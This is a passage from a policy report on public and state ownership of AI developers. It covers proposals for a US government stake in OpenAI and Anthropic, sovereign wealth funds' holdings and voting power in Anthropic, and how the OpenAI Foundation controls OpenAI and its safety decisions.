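The Intel deal is a limited legal precedent for taking stakes in AI developers. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* says that the Commerce Department apparently relied on its "other transaction authority", a power to make agreements outside the usual rules for grants and contracts. Congress had already provided the money, so the department mainly changed what it received in return. OpenAI does not have billions of dollars in pending federal grants that the government could convert into shares.

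If OpenAI donated shares, an agency might be able to accept them under existing powers to receive gifts. But a fund like Alaska's would need legislation for at least three reasons. Only Congress could force unwilling companies to contribute. Federal law also forbids agencies to set up a corporation to act for them without specific authorization. And the Constitution prevents the Treasury from paying citizens unless Congress has approved the spending. Depositing money in Trump Accounts may need less new law. In December 2025 Michael and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion for children's accounts, and OpenAI's owners could presumably give cash in a similar way.

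The administration might try to get shares without a new law. By June 2026 it had stakes in roughly 20 companies, including the mining company MP Materials, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations counts about 30 deals and accuses the government of stretching federal law to make them. Lawfare expects that someone will eventually sue if Trump regularly demands shares in return for contracts, permits or licenses, but thinks a more selective approach could avoid the courts, because a company that has just made a deal with the government is unlikely to challenge it. Lawfare concludes that Congress must legislate if it wants to oversee or limit these stakes.

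Paisner's lawsuit suggests that shareholders may sue even when the company will not. OpenAI's directors would have to explain why giving away $42.6 billion was good for the company, which would be harder than defending Intel's exchange of shares for cash. They might argue that the gift would earn public trust, but critics would suspect that the company expected lighter regulation in return.

From January, any law would also have to pass a Democratic Congress and get Trump's signature. Trump and Sanders both like public ownership, but a 5% stake without control is very different from a 50% stake with board seats. Some of Trump's allies oppose even a small stake. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned on the morning of Trump's June remarks that nationalizing AI would speed up a merger of corporate and government power.

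### What Anthropic has proposed

The reported 5% plan includes Anthropic, but there is no good evidence that Anthropic supports it. Sanders fairly states that some leading AI companies have endorsed a public fund, and he quotes OpenAI. But Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* claims that Anthropic "endorsed similar ideas" about six months before OpenAI's April paper.

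That overstates Anthropic's position. It has listed such funds only as an idea to study and is not yet ready to advocate them. It does favor putting AI shares into accounts for individual citizens, which would resemble Trump Accounts more than a sovereign fund but would not be limited to children. At the values in the table, a 5% stake in Anthropic would put about $142 into an account for each American, and even double that would be less than a week's wages for most workers.

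In July, Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a government stake in the company (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). CoinGape attributes Anthropic's denial to a source who spoke to Reuters, so that denial may be no better documented than the original reports about OpenAI.

### The talks since September

Trump returned to the subject in an interview with TIME (2026) on 28 September, ruling out nationalizing the leading AI developers. When the interviewers asked why the government had not taken shares in them as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan. His answer did not cover the size of a stake or what the public would receive.

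The next day, several of the same companies signed the White House accord on AI. CoinGape describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and security. Those commitments include neither shares nor a public fund, so there is no evidence that the companies offered ownership as part of the accord. The accord shows that the administration can get voluntary promises from AI companies without owning shares in them.

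OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. A listing would give a fund a daily market price for its shares and an easier way to sell them. It would also make donating shares more complicated, because the donation would dilute the stakes of thousands of new shareholders. OpenAI could more easily issue the government's shares before a listing and tell new investors about them, but it has not announced a plan to do so.

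Trump has since suggested a government stake in Nvidia, according to a 1 December report cited in finanzen.at's *President Trump Wants the Government to Buy Nvidia Stock* (2026). The government had held no talks with Nvidia and proposed no size or price. At the company's end-2025 value of about $4.5 trillion, buying 5% would cost about $225 billion, roughly 25 times the price of the Intel stake.

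## State funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore as shareholders in Anthropic

The US government is still considering stakes in AI developers, but several other governments already have them. MGX of Abu Dhabi, the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC all invested in Anthropic before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Unlike the Treasury under the Sanders bill, they paid for their shares and got very little power over the company.

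GIC has managed Singapore's foreign reserves since 1981, and the Qatar Investment Authority invests Qatar's surplus, which comes mostly from natural gas. Both are conventional sovereign wealth funds. MGX is harder to classify because Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded it in 2024 with the AI company G42, and because it also invests money from outside investors. Gulf News reports that MGX raised $49 billion from sovereign funds, pension funds and other institutions this summer for an AI fund.

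### What the funds paid and gained

Anthropic's value rose about eightfold between September 2025 and its listing. The table shows when GIC and MGX invested, based on announcements from Anthropic (2025, 2026) and The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic raised ($ billion) | Value afterwards ($ billion) | GIC | MGX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
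| September 2025 | 13 | 183 | Took part | Not named |
| February 2026 | 30 | 380 | Co-led | Co-led |
| May 2026 | 65 | 965 | Co-led | Took part |
| November 2026 (listing) | 81.3 | About 1,500 | Kept its stake | Bought more |

GIC put more than $4.5 billion into the three private rounds. At the listing price of $83 a share, its stake was worth about $15 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Chong cites in *‘IPO and beyond’*. The stake would have been worth about $17.6 billion at the first day's close of $97.17, and about $16.1 billion the next day, when the shares fell to about $88.90. GIC says it will stay invested.

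MGX's gain was about $20 billion at the first day's close, according to its spokesperson. The spokesperson did not disclose what MGX had paid or how many shares it owned, so outsiders cannot calculate its rate of return. The stake must have been worth more than $20 billion, so the next day's 8.5% fall cost MGX at least $1.7 billion on paper.

Much less is known about Qatar's investment. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among the significant investors in September 2025, and The National calls it a major backer, but neither gives an amount. Two other state investors, the Abu Dhabi Investment Council and Singapore's Temasek, also own shares. Temasek joined the May round.

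These gains came despite dilution. A fund that invested $1 billion in September 2025 and nothing afterwards would have owned 0.55% of Anthropic. If the company had issued new shares only in the later rounds, in the listing and in a $26 billion private sale alongside it, the fund's stake would have fallen to 0.44% but been worth $6.5 billion at the listing price.

### What a share in Anthropic controls

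Anthropic has five classes of stock, and its listing prospectus (the disclosure document that it filed with the US securities regulator) largely separates ownership of the company's value from control. The table draws on International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Who holds it | Share of the company's value | Votes |
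|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | None | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few special matters |

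MGX bought Class A shares at the listing, and the funds' earlier shares are presumably Class A too. GIC's $15 billion stake is about 181 million shares, or 1.4% of the shares that existed at the listing. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general votes, which gives GIC roughly 0.7%. GIC's voting share is probably somewhat higher, because Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which do not vote. Even if the state funds bought every Class A share, the founders could outvote them on general matters.

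The Class F share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes, however much of the company they own, and a majority of the seven decides how to vote it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their Class A holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares including some stock options, or roughly 9% of the company. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave them with less than 2% of the company but the same 50.1% of the votes.

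The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses members of Anthropic's board. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes their backgrounds as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the original design, the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

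The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, but a board normally can, and the trust could replace its directors if they refused. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so a state fund cannot join this group by buying shares.

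The founders' control can end if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. Class A shareholders would then decide most general votes, but the trust would still choose most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would also begin serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all the directors the trust does not choose at once.

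The prospectus discloses the rights of each share class, but agreements with individual investors are harder to see. Investors in private rounds often negotiate access to financial information, the right to join later rounds or the right to send an observer to board meetings. Many of these rights end when a company lists. Press accounts of the prospectus mention no special rights for MGX, GIC or Qatar, but such rights could still exist.

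### Mission before returns

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon business opportunities to serve that purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a warning about decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". If such a decision reduced the share price by 10%, GIC's stake, valued at the listing price, would lose about $1.5 billion.

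Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit and purpose. In a listed company, they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. GIC and MGX easily qualify, but they would find it hard to win because directors meet their duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision and choose something a sensible person could approve.

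Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic because of its legal form. Demand was strong, and the company priced its shares above its initial range of $70 to $78. The mission may still have affected the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same business as an ordinary corporation.

### No dividends, and more shares to come

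Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends on Class A shares "in the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The state funds therefore earn no cash from holding their shares, but Singapore's GIC can wait because the country's budget draws on the expected return of its reserves as a whole rather than dividends from one company.

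Anthropic also has other uses for its cash. It has agreed to buy computing capacity over the next several years, and it must pay for much of that capacity whether or not it uses it. The Los Angeles Times puts these commitments at roughly $500 billion and thezvi at roughly $800 billion because they count different contracts.

Existing owners will probably be diluted further even if Anthropic never raises money again. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the $1.5 trillion valuation includes stock options, restricted stock and similar claims, and that the company was worth about $1.1 trillion without them. If all these claims became shares, an investor with 1% of the existing stock would end up with about 0.73%. But the founders' and the trust's votes do not shrink when Anthropic issues shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic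 founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

Anthropic's charitable plans could dilute investors further. In October the company said it would commit 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing value, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholder approval. The fund could give money to nonprofits, support workers affected by AI or make direct payments to particular groups. Anthropic would wholly own the fund, and its shares in Anthropic would be non-voting.

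The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline, as Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The announcement did not disclose the baseline or explain exactly how the steps would work. At four times the baseline, the fund would receive an extra 12% if each step equals half the baseline, but only 6% if each step must be 50% above the previous one. Investors knew about the initial 5% before the listing and may have allowed for it in the price, but they could hardly have priced the later additions accurately.

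### The contrast with SpaceX

SpaceX, which owns xAI, also sells shares to the public while keeping control in private hands. Its listing in June 2026 raised about $86 billion at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. As The Straits Times notes, the listing concentrated power with Elon Musk. At Anthropic, four of the seven founders must agree before they can use their 50.1%, and a separate trust chooses most of the board.

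A state fund is a minority shareholder with little influence in either company, but the risks differ. A fund that invests in SpaceX depends heavily on Musk's judgment, health and political relationships, while one that invests in Anthropic depends on several people who have told investors that they may give up profit for the mission. xAI was once a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, but dropped that status in 2024. A fund that cares only about returns might prefer SpaceX's arrangement if it trusts Musk to pursue them. A government that worries about dangerous AI has more reason to prefer Anthropic's, because people outside management can replace most of the board.

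### MGX's stakes in rival developers

MGX also owns shares in Anthropic's competitors. It has invested in OpenAI repeatedly, most recently as a co-leader of a $122 billion round in March 2026. It joined xAI's $20 billion round in January of that year, before xAI merged with SpaceX. In France, it is planning a large computing campus with Mistral, another AI developer, and Mistral would get priority access.

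This protects MGX against competition among the developers. If customers leave Anthropic for OpenAI, MGX's stake in OpenAI gains part of what its stake in Anthropic loses. But if businesses decide that AI is not worth the cost, all of these holdings would probably lose value, along with MGX's data centers. Norway's oil fund also has large technology holdings, but its bonds and its shares in thousands of other companies could limit its losses.

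MGX also holds shares in companies that have contracts with each other. Anthropic has committed to pay a SpaceX subsidiary $120.5 billion for computing, so MGX owns part of both the customer and the supplier. A higher price for computing would hurt Anthropic and help SpaceX. MGX is a partner in Stargate, the data center venture with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, and it joined other investors in buying the American company Aligned Data Centers. MGX's founding partner G42 is building a one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and others.

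An investor in several rivals may also learn things from one that would help another. MGX's directors discussed the revenue growth of both Anthropic and OpenAI at an October meeting, according to Gulf News, though this does not show that they had confidential figures or passed anything on. Sam Altman has said under oath that OpenAI warned investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they made more than passive investments in competitors. It is unclear whether OpenAI considers MGX's other stakes passive. US competition law generally prevents one investor from placing representatives on the boards of two competing companies.

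GIC has also introduced Anthropic's managers to business leaders, helped with the company's computing infrastructure and invested in Ode, which helps companies adopt Anthropic's technology. An investor that brings in customers and further funding has more influence than 0.7% of the votes would give it.

### Anthropic's doubts about Gulf money

When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of the shares. That money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic, so the purchase wasn't part of a funding round. Gulf News is therefore right to call Qatar the first Middle Eastern investor in an Anthropic funding round, although Abu Dhabi already owned part of the company.

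In July 2025 Wired published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told employees that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without that capital.

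Amodei distinguished between accepting money and building large AI data centers in the Gulf. He still opposed the data centers because authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He also saw that investors might gain influence without formal rights, since a company that hopes for their money in the next round may hesitate to refuse them. He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without making other concessions, and refusing if investors asked for them.

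Six weeks later Anthropic announced Qatar's investment, and by February 2026 MGX was co-leading a round. The company had clearly decided that the benefits outweighed its doubts. There is little evidence on whether it has since resisted pressure from these investors, but what exists is favorable. The National lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco, Oracle and SoftBank as G42's partners in the Abu Dhabi data center, but not Anthropic. Such a list would not show private requests from investors or Anthropic's replies.

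The listing has probably weakened the investors' leverage. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, raised another $107.3 billion in November and can now sell shares to the public. But its computing commitments are several times larger than its cash, and if revenue falls short, it may again need investors who can invest very large sums at short notice.

### US limits on foreign state investors

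American law also limits how much control a foreign government can gain over a company. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or force the investor to sell.

For most companies, the committee can act only if the foreign investor would gain control. A 2018 law extended its reach to smaller stakes in businesses that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, which may well include AI developers. Such a stake comes under review if it gives the investor any of three things:

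- a seat or observer on the board, or the right to nominate one
- access to technical information that is not public
- a role in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares

Notifying the committee is often voluntary, but an investor that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government must do so in advance if it would get at least 25% of the votes in one of these businesses. GIC's stake in Anthropic is far smaller than that. Certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from some of these rules, but those from Singapore and the Gulf are not.

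The committee's review of G42's investment in the American chipmaker Cerebras held up Cerebras's planned stock market listing in 2024. The companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that the committee had cleared it. The committee keeps its reviews confidential, so the public usually learns of one only when a company discloses it. This makes it hard to tell whether the committee examined MGX's or Qatar's investments in Anthropic.

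In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump welcomed passive foreign investment, in which stakes carry no votes, board seats or access to technology, and promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries. The United States therefore makes it fairly easy for foreign governments to share in the profits of its AI companies, but difficult for them to acquire the kind of power that Sanders wants for the American public.

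### The Santiago Principles and what the funds disclose

Officials from the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Singapore helped draft the Santiago Principles at a time when Western governments feared that state funds would invest for political reasons. The principles cover a fund's legal basis and objectives, its governance, and its investments and risks. Funds assess their own compliance, and nobody can penalize them for falling short.

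Several of the principles apply directly to AI holdings. A fund should publish enough financial information to show that it invests for economic reasons. If it also has other aims, it should state them in its investment policy. It should explain its general approach to voting shares in listed companies and should not use privileged information or improper government influence to compete with private investors.

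GIC publishes an annual report with its mix of assets and its long-term returns, including its 20-year return after inflation. It does not publish the total value of its portfolio, because the Singapore government believes that doing so would help speculators attack the currency. Citizens can therefore judge how well GIC has invested over two decades, but they cannot work out how much of the country's reserves depends on Anthropic.

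MGX releases summaries of its board meetings and told the press how much it had gained on Anthropic, but not what it paid or how large its stake is. The gain is of limited use without the cost, because investors tend to publicize their successes. Qatar's fund has traditionally disclosed the least of the three, and this is also true of its Anthropic stake. Norway's oil fund, by comparison, publishes the value of its holding in every company and how it votes.

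After the listing, reports in early 2027 could show how much of Anthropic some of these funds own, because US rules require large investment managers to report their holdings of listed American shares every quarter.

The principles also call for independence from government, which is harder to establish. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who has chaired MGX since its launch, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and chairs G42. Singapore's political leaders sit on GIC's board, though GIC says the government does not interfere in individual investments. MGX has the more serious conflict, because Abu Dhabi wants to build an AI industry at home and needs American chips and partners to do it. The principles would allow MGX to invest partly for that purpose if it disclosed that aim.

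The principle on voting is less important at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote everyone else on general matters. A state fund is more likely to influence the company by offering more capital, finding customers or giving it access to data centers. The Santiago Principles do not require a fund to publish records of such offers or its meetings with a company's managers.

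## The OpenAI Foundation: a charity whose wealth is the company it controls

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that no government owns, and citizens have no claim to a payment from it. It counts as a public fund because the law obliges it to use its assets for a public purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), it had $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. That is nearly twice the size of Alaska's fund. Nearly all of these assets are shares in OpenAI or rights to shares. The Foundation also controls OpenAI, while the state funds that invested in Anthropic have a lot of money at stake but almost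 no power over the company.

### The original profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations. By 2018 its board recognized that donations would not pay for the computing power it needed, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. The company capped what investors and employees could earn, and any profit beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit, as OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) explains.

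OpenAI announced in 2019 that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

The table applies the same idea to a whole company, assuming that the caps of all investors and employees total $200 billion. It compares the nonprofit's income with what a plain 26% share would bring. For simplicity, it omits a separate capped stake that the nonprofit received in 2019 in exchange for assets.

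| Profit paid out over the company's life ($ billion) | Nonprofit's part under the cap ($ billion) | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 39 |
| 270 | 70 | 70 |
| 500 | 300 | 130 |
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 1,300 |

Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received little or nothing if the company were moderately successful, and almost everything if it were extraordinarily successful. A company that pays out $5 trillion has probably automated a great deal of human work, so the public's share would have been largest when people needed it most. But investors would have been paid first, so the nonprofit might have waited decades for its money.

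### Shares and a warrant instead of the cap

OpenAI told California's attorney general that many investors had turned down its recent funding rounds because its structure prevented it from offering them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that the structure change. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, both objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

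OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with no caps on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant that pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in October 2040. For example, if a share was worth $10 at the restructuring, the target would be $100. If the warrant covered three million shares, it would be worthless at a share price of $99, but at $150 the Foundation would receive $50 of stock for each share covered, or $150 million in total. OpenAI does not say how many shares the warrant actually covers. The company was worth about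 $500 billion at the restructuring, so a tenfold rise in the share price implies a value of $5 trillion, or $7.5 trillion if the number of shares has grown by half by then.

The nonprofit therefore gave up most of the profit from extreme success in return for a large stake it could sell right away. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation, emphasizes the immediate stake, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The blogger thezvi focuses on what the nonprofit gave up, arguing in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that it had owned most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with about a quarter of the shares.

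The disagreement is about what would have happened without the change. If OpenAI could have raised the same money with the caps in place, the nonprofit made a bad bargain, because OpenAI's leaders expect the kind of success shown in the bottom row of the table. If investors would have left, the nonprofit would have kept a claim on nearly all the profits of a company that had fallen behind. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying that investors would leave, but the cost of computing makes the claim believable. The warrant also gives the Foundation back part of what it lost, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

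Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued to undo the conversion. A judge dismissed the case in 2026 after a jury found that he had filed it too late, according to WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. The verdict did not settle whether the nonprofit got a fair price.

### The stake in 2026

OpenAI's value has risen quickly since then, but the company has also issued many new shares. In February 2026 OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at more than $180 billion, about 25% of the company's $730 billion valuation before new money came in. The company raised $122 billion in the round that closed in March, which brought its value to $852 billion and reduced every existing owner's percentage stake by about a seventh.

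In November, OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

| Date | Company's value ($ billion) | Foundation's stake ($ billion) | Share of the company |
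|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 500 | 130 | 26% |
| February 2026, before new money | 730 | Just over 180 | 25% |
| March 2026, after new money | 852 | About 180 | 21% |
| November 2026 | 1,250 | About 260 | 21% |

The last two percentages are estimates that assume the Foundation has neither sold shares nor received more. They leave out the warrant, which the tax filing valued at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reported in October that, according to the company, the Foundation owns about a quarter of it. A quarter would be worth about $310 billion in November. The company may have been rounding an older figure, but this leaves a $50 billion uncertainty about the holdings of the country's largest charity.

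More dilution is likely. OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion in cash this year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If it raised all $85 billion by selling new shares at its November value, the Foundation's 21% would fall to a little under 20%. OpenAI has also reportedly offered to give the US government 5% of the company. If it issued new shares for that gift, the Foundation's stake would lose about $13 billion in value.

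In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which it has since delayed. CNBC expects the listing in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

### Control over the board and over safety

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which lets it appoint every member of the company's board and replace them at any time, whatever percentage of the company it owns. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N stock or, with an exception for acquisitions, create other shares with votes on directors. The Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds Class N stock, and only its own board can decide to give up that stock.

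The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists stronger safety conditions than an ordinary public benefit corporation has to meet. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or stop the release of a model, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

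These powers may be weaker than they look because almost the same people sit on both boards. At the restructuring the Foundation had nine directors, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Eight of them also became directors of the company. The ninth, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. So every other Foundation director eligible for the committee was also a director of the company whose releases it could stop.

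OpenAI promised to partly separate the two boards within a year. Delaware requires at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board. California requires the second to be someone who was already a director when OpenAI made the promise. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. If he stays off the company's board, he would meet Delaware's condition but not California's, because he is a new director. Either way, two directors who serve only the Foundation could easily be outvoted on a board of about nine.

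OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". This has some merit, since directors who never see the business may not know when to intervene. California tries to limit the conflict by requiring directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on the separate duties they owe to each. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

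The nonprofit tried once to impose its values on the business, so Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was not quite right when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because it has never imposed them. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, and that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone.

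The board had full legal authority throughout, but it lost because the company would have been worth very little without its staff. Critics said the employees were protecting the value of their shares. OpenAI calls that claim outrageous and unsupported. The board also explained its reasons poorly, so the episode is weaker evidence of how staff would react to a well-argued safety decision. But employees now hold ordinary shares with no cap, so they have more to lose from such a decision than they did in 2023.

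### Grants and reporting

The Foundation has been slow to turn its wealth into grants. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations. At the restructuring it committed $25 billion, with no deadline. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 it pledged to grant at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The money goes to disease research, protection against the risks of AI, and help for charities that want to use AI. In May the Foundation set aside $250 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

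At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last until about 2051. Neither attorney general set a minimum for yearly spending. An organization that expects AGI soon has a weak case for spending slowly, although a new charity needs time to hire staff and find good projects.

A shortage of cash may be part of the explanation. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and it cannot expect dividends from OpenAI soon. Large grants therefore have to come from selling shares, borrowing against them or new donations. The full $25 billion equals about a tenth of its stake at November's valuation.

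The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Members of the Foundation's board meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff meet it every quarter. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its own right to appoint directors. The agreement does not require the attorney general's consent to these changes, although he keeps his ordinary powers to protect charitable assets. The agreement also does not require OpenAI to publish what it tells him or to disclose the safety committee's decisions on whether to stop a release.

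### When the mission would lower the share price

Suppose the safety committee delays OpenAI's next model by six months because it might help people build biological weapons. A rival takes some of the customers, and OpenAI's shares fall 10%. The Foundation loses about $26 billion, which is more than its whole grant commitment. The directors would have to weigh definite harm to their medical research and AI safety programs against an uncertain benefit, since nobody may ever know whether the delay prevented a weapon from being built.

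The law is clear that Foundation directors owe their duty to the mission, not to the size of the endowment, so they may give up $26 billion if they believe the delay does more for humanity than the grants would. OpenAI says its structure aligns the company's and the Foundation's incentives, because the company's growth pays for the Foundation's work. That is true most of the time. But the safety committee exists for the cases when growth and safety conflict, and in those cases the Foundation's wealth is a reason to approve the model's release.

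The warrant makes this worse. It is worth nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold, so its value depends heavily on a small chance of enormous growth. If the share price is slightly below the target as 2040 approaches, the Foundation will have a strong financial reason to avoid anything that might keep the price from rising.

Selling shares would reduce the Foundation's dependence on OpenAI. The Foundation can appoint directors as long as it holds Class N stock, whatever percentage of the company it owns, so it could probably sell most of its stake and keep control. If it had moved four-fifths of its wealth into other investments, the same six-month delay would cost it about $5 billion. That loss would be much easier to accept, but selling would also give up most of the gain if OpenAI keeps growing.

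### The demand for a separate owner

In April 2025, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. It wanted them held by an independent charity that shared no directors with the company. The coalition objects that with shared boards "it becomes hard to tell whose interests are being served" (quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly). Other charities have similar worries, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026).

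OpenAI replied that the petition misunderstood the facts and the law. It said that the nonprofit had always used its assets for charitable purposes, that nonprofit control would keep charitable funding in line with the company's revenue and profits, and that the nonprofit could also use OpenAI's research and staff. California later made this access to research and staff binding. The company must provide reasonable services free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

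The reply contains good reasons for a close relationship between the charity and the company, but no reason why the body that controls safety must also own a fortune in the company's shares. OpenAI could split these jobs between two organizations. One would appoint the board and run the safety committee without owning any valuable shares, much like Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic. The other would hold the shares, sell them when it chose and make the grants.

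This split would remove the conflict from the safety decision, but an independent charity with $260 billion of OpenAI stock and no responsibility for safety might still press for faster growth as hard as any other investor. The controlling body would have no money of its own and might depend on the company for staff and information. The split still seems better for safety decisions than the present arrangement, provided the controlling body has a guaranteed budget.

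The attorneys general did not require a separate owner. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign group Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, called the result contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. In a 2026 letter described by the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI asked California for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any listing, and for a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects against conflicts.

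### US tax limits on foundations that own businesses

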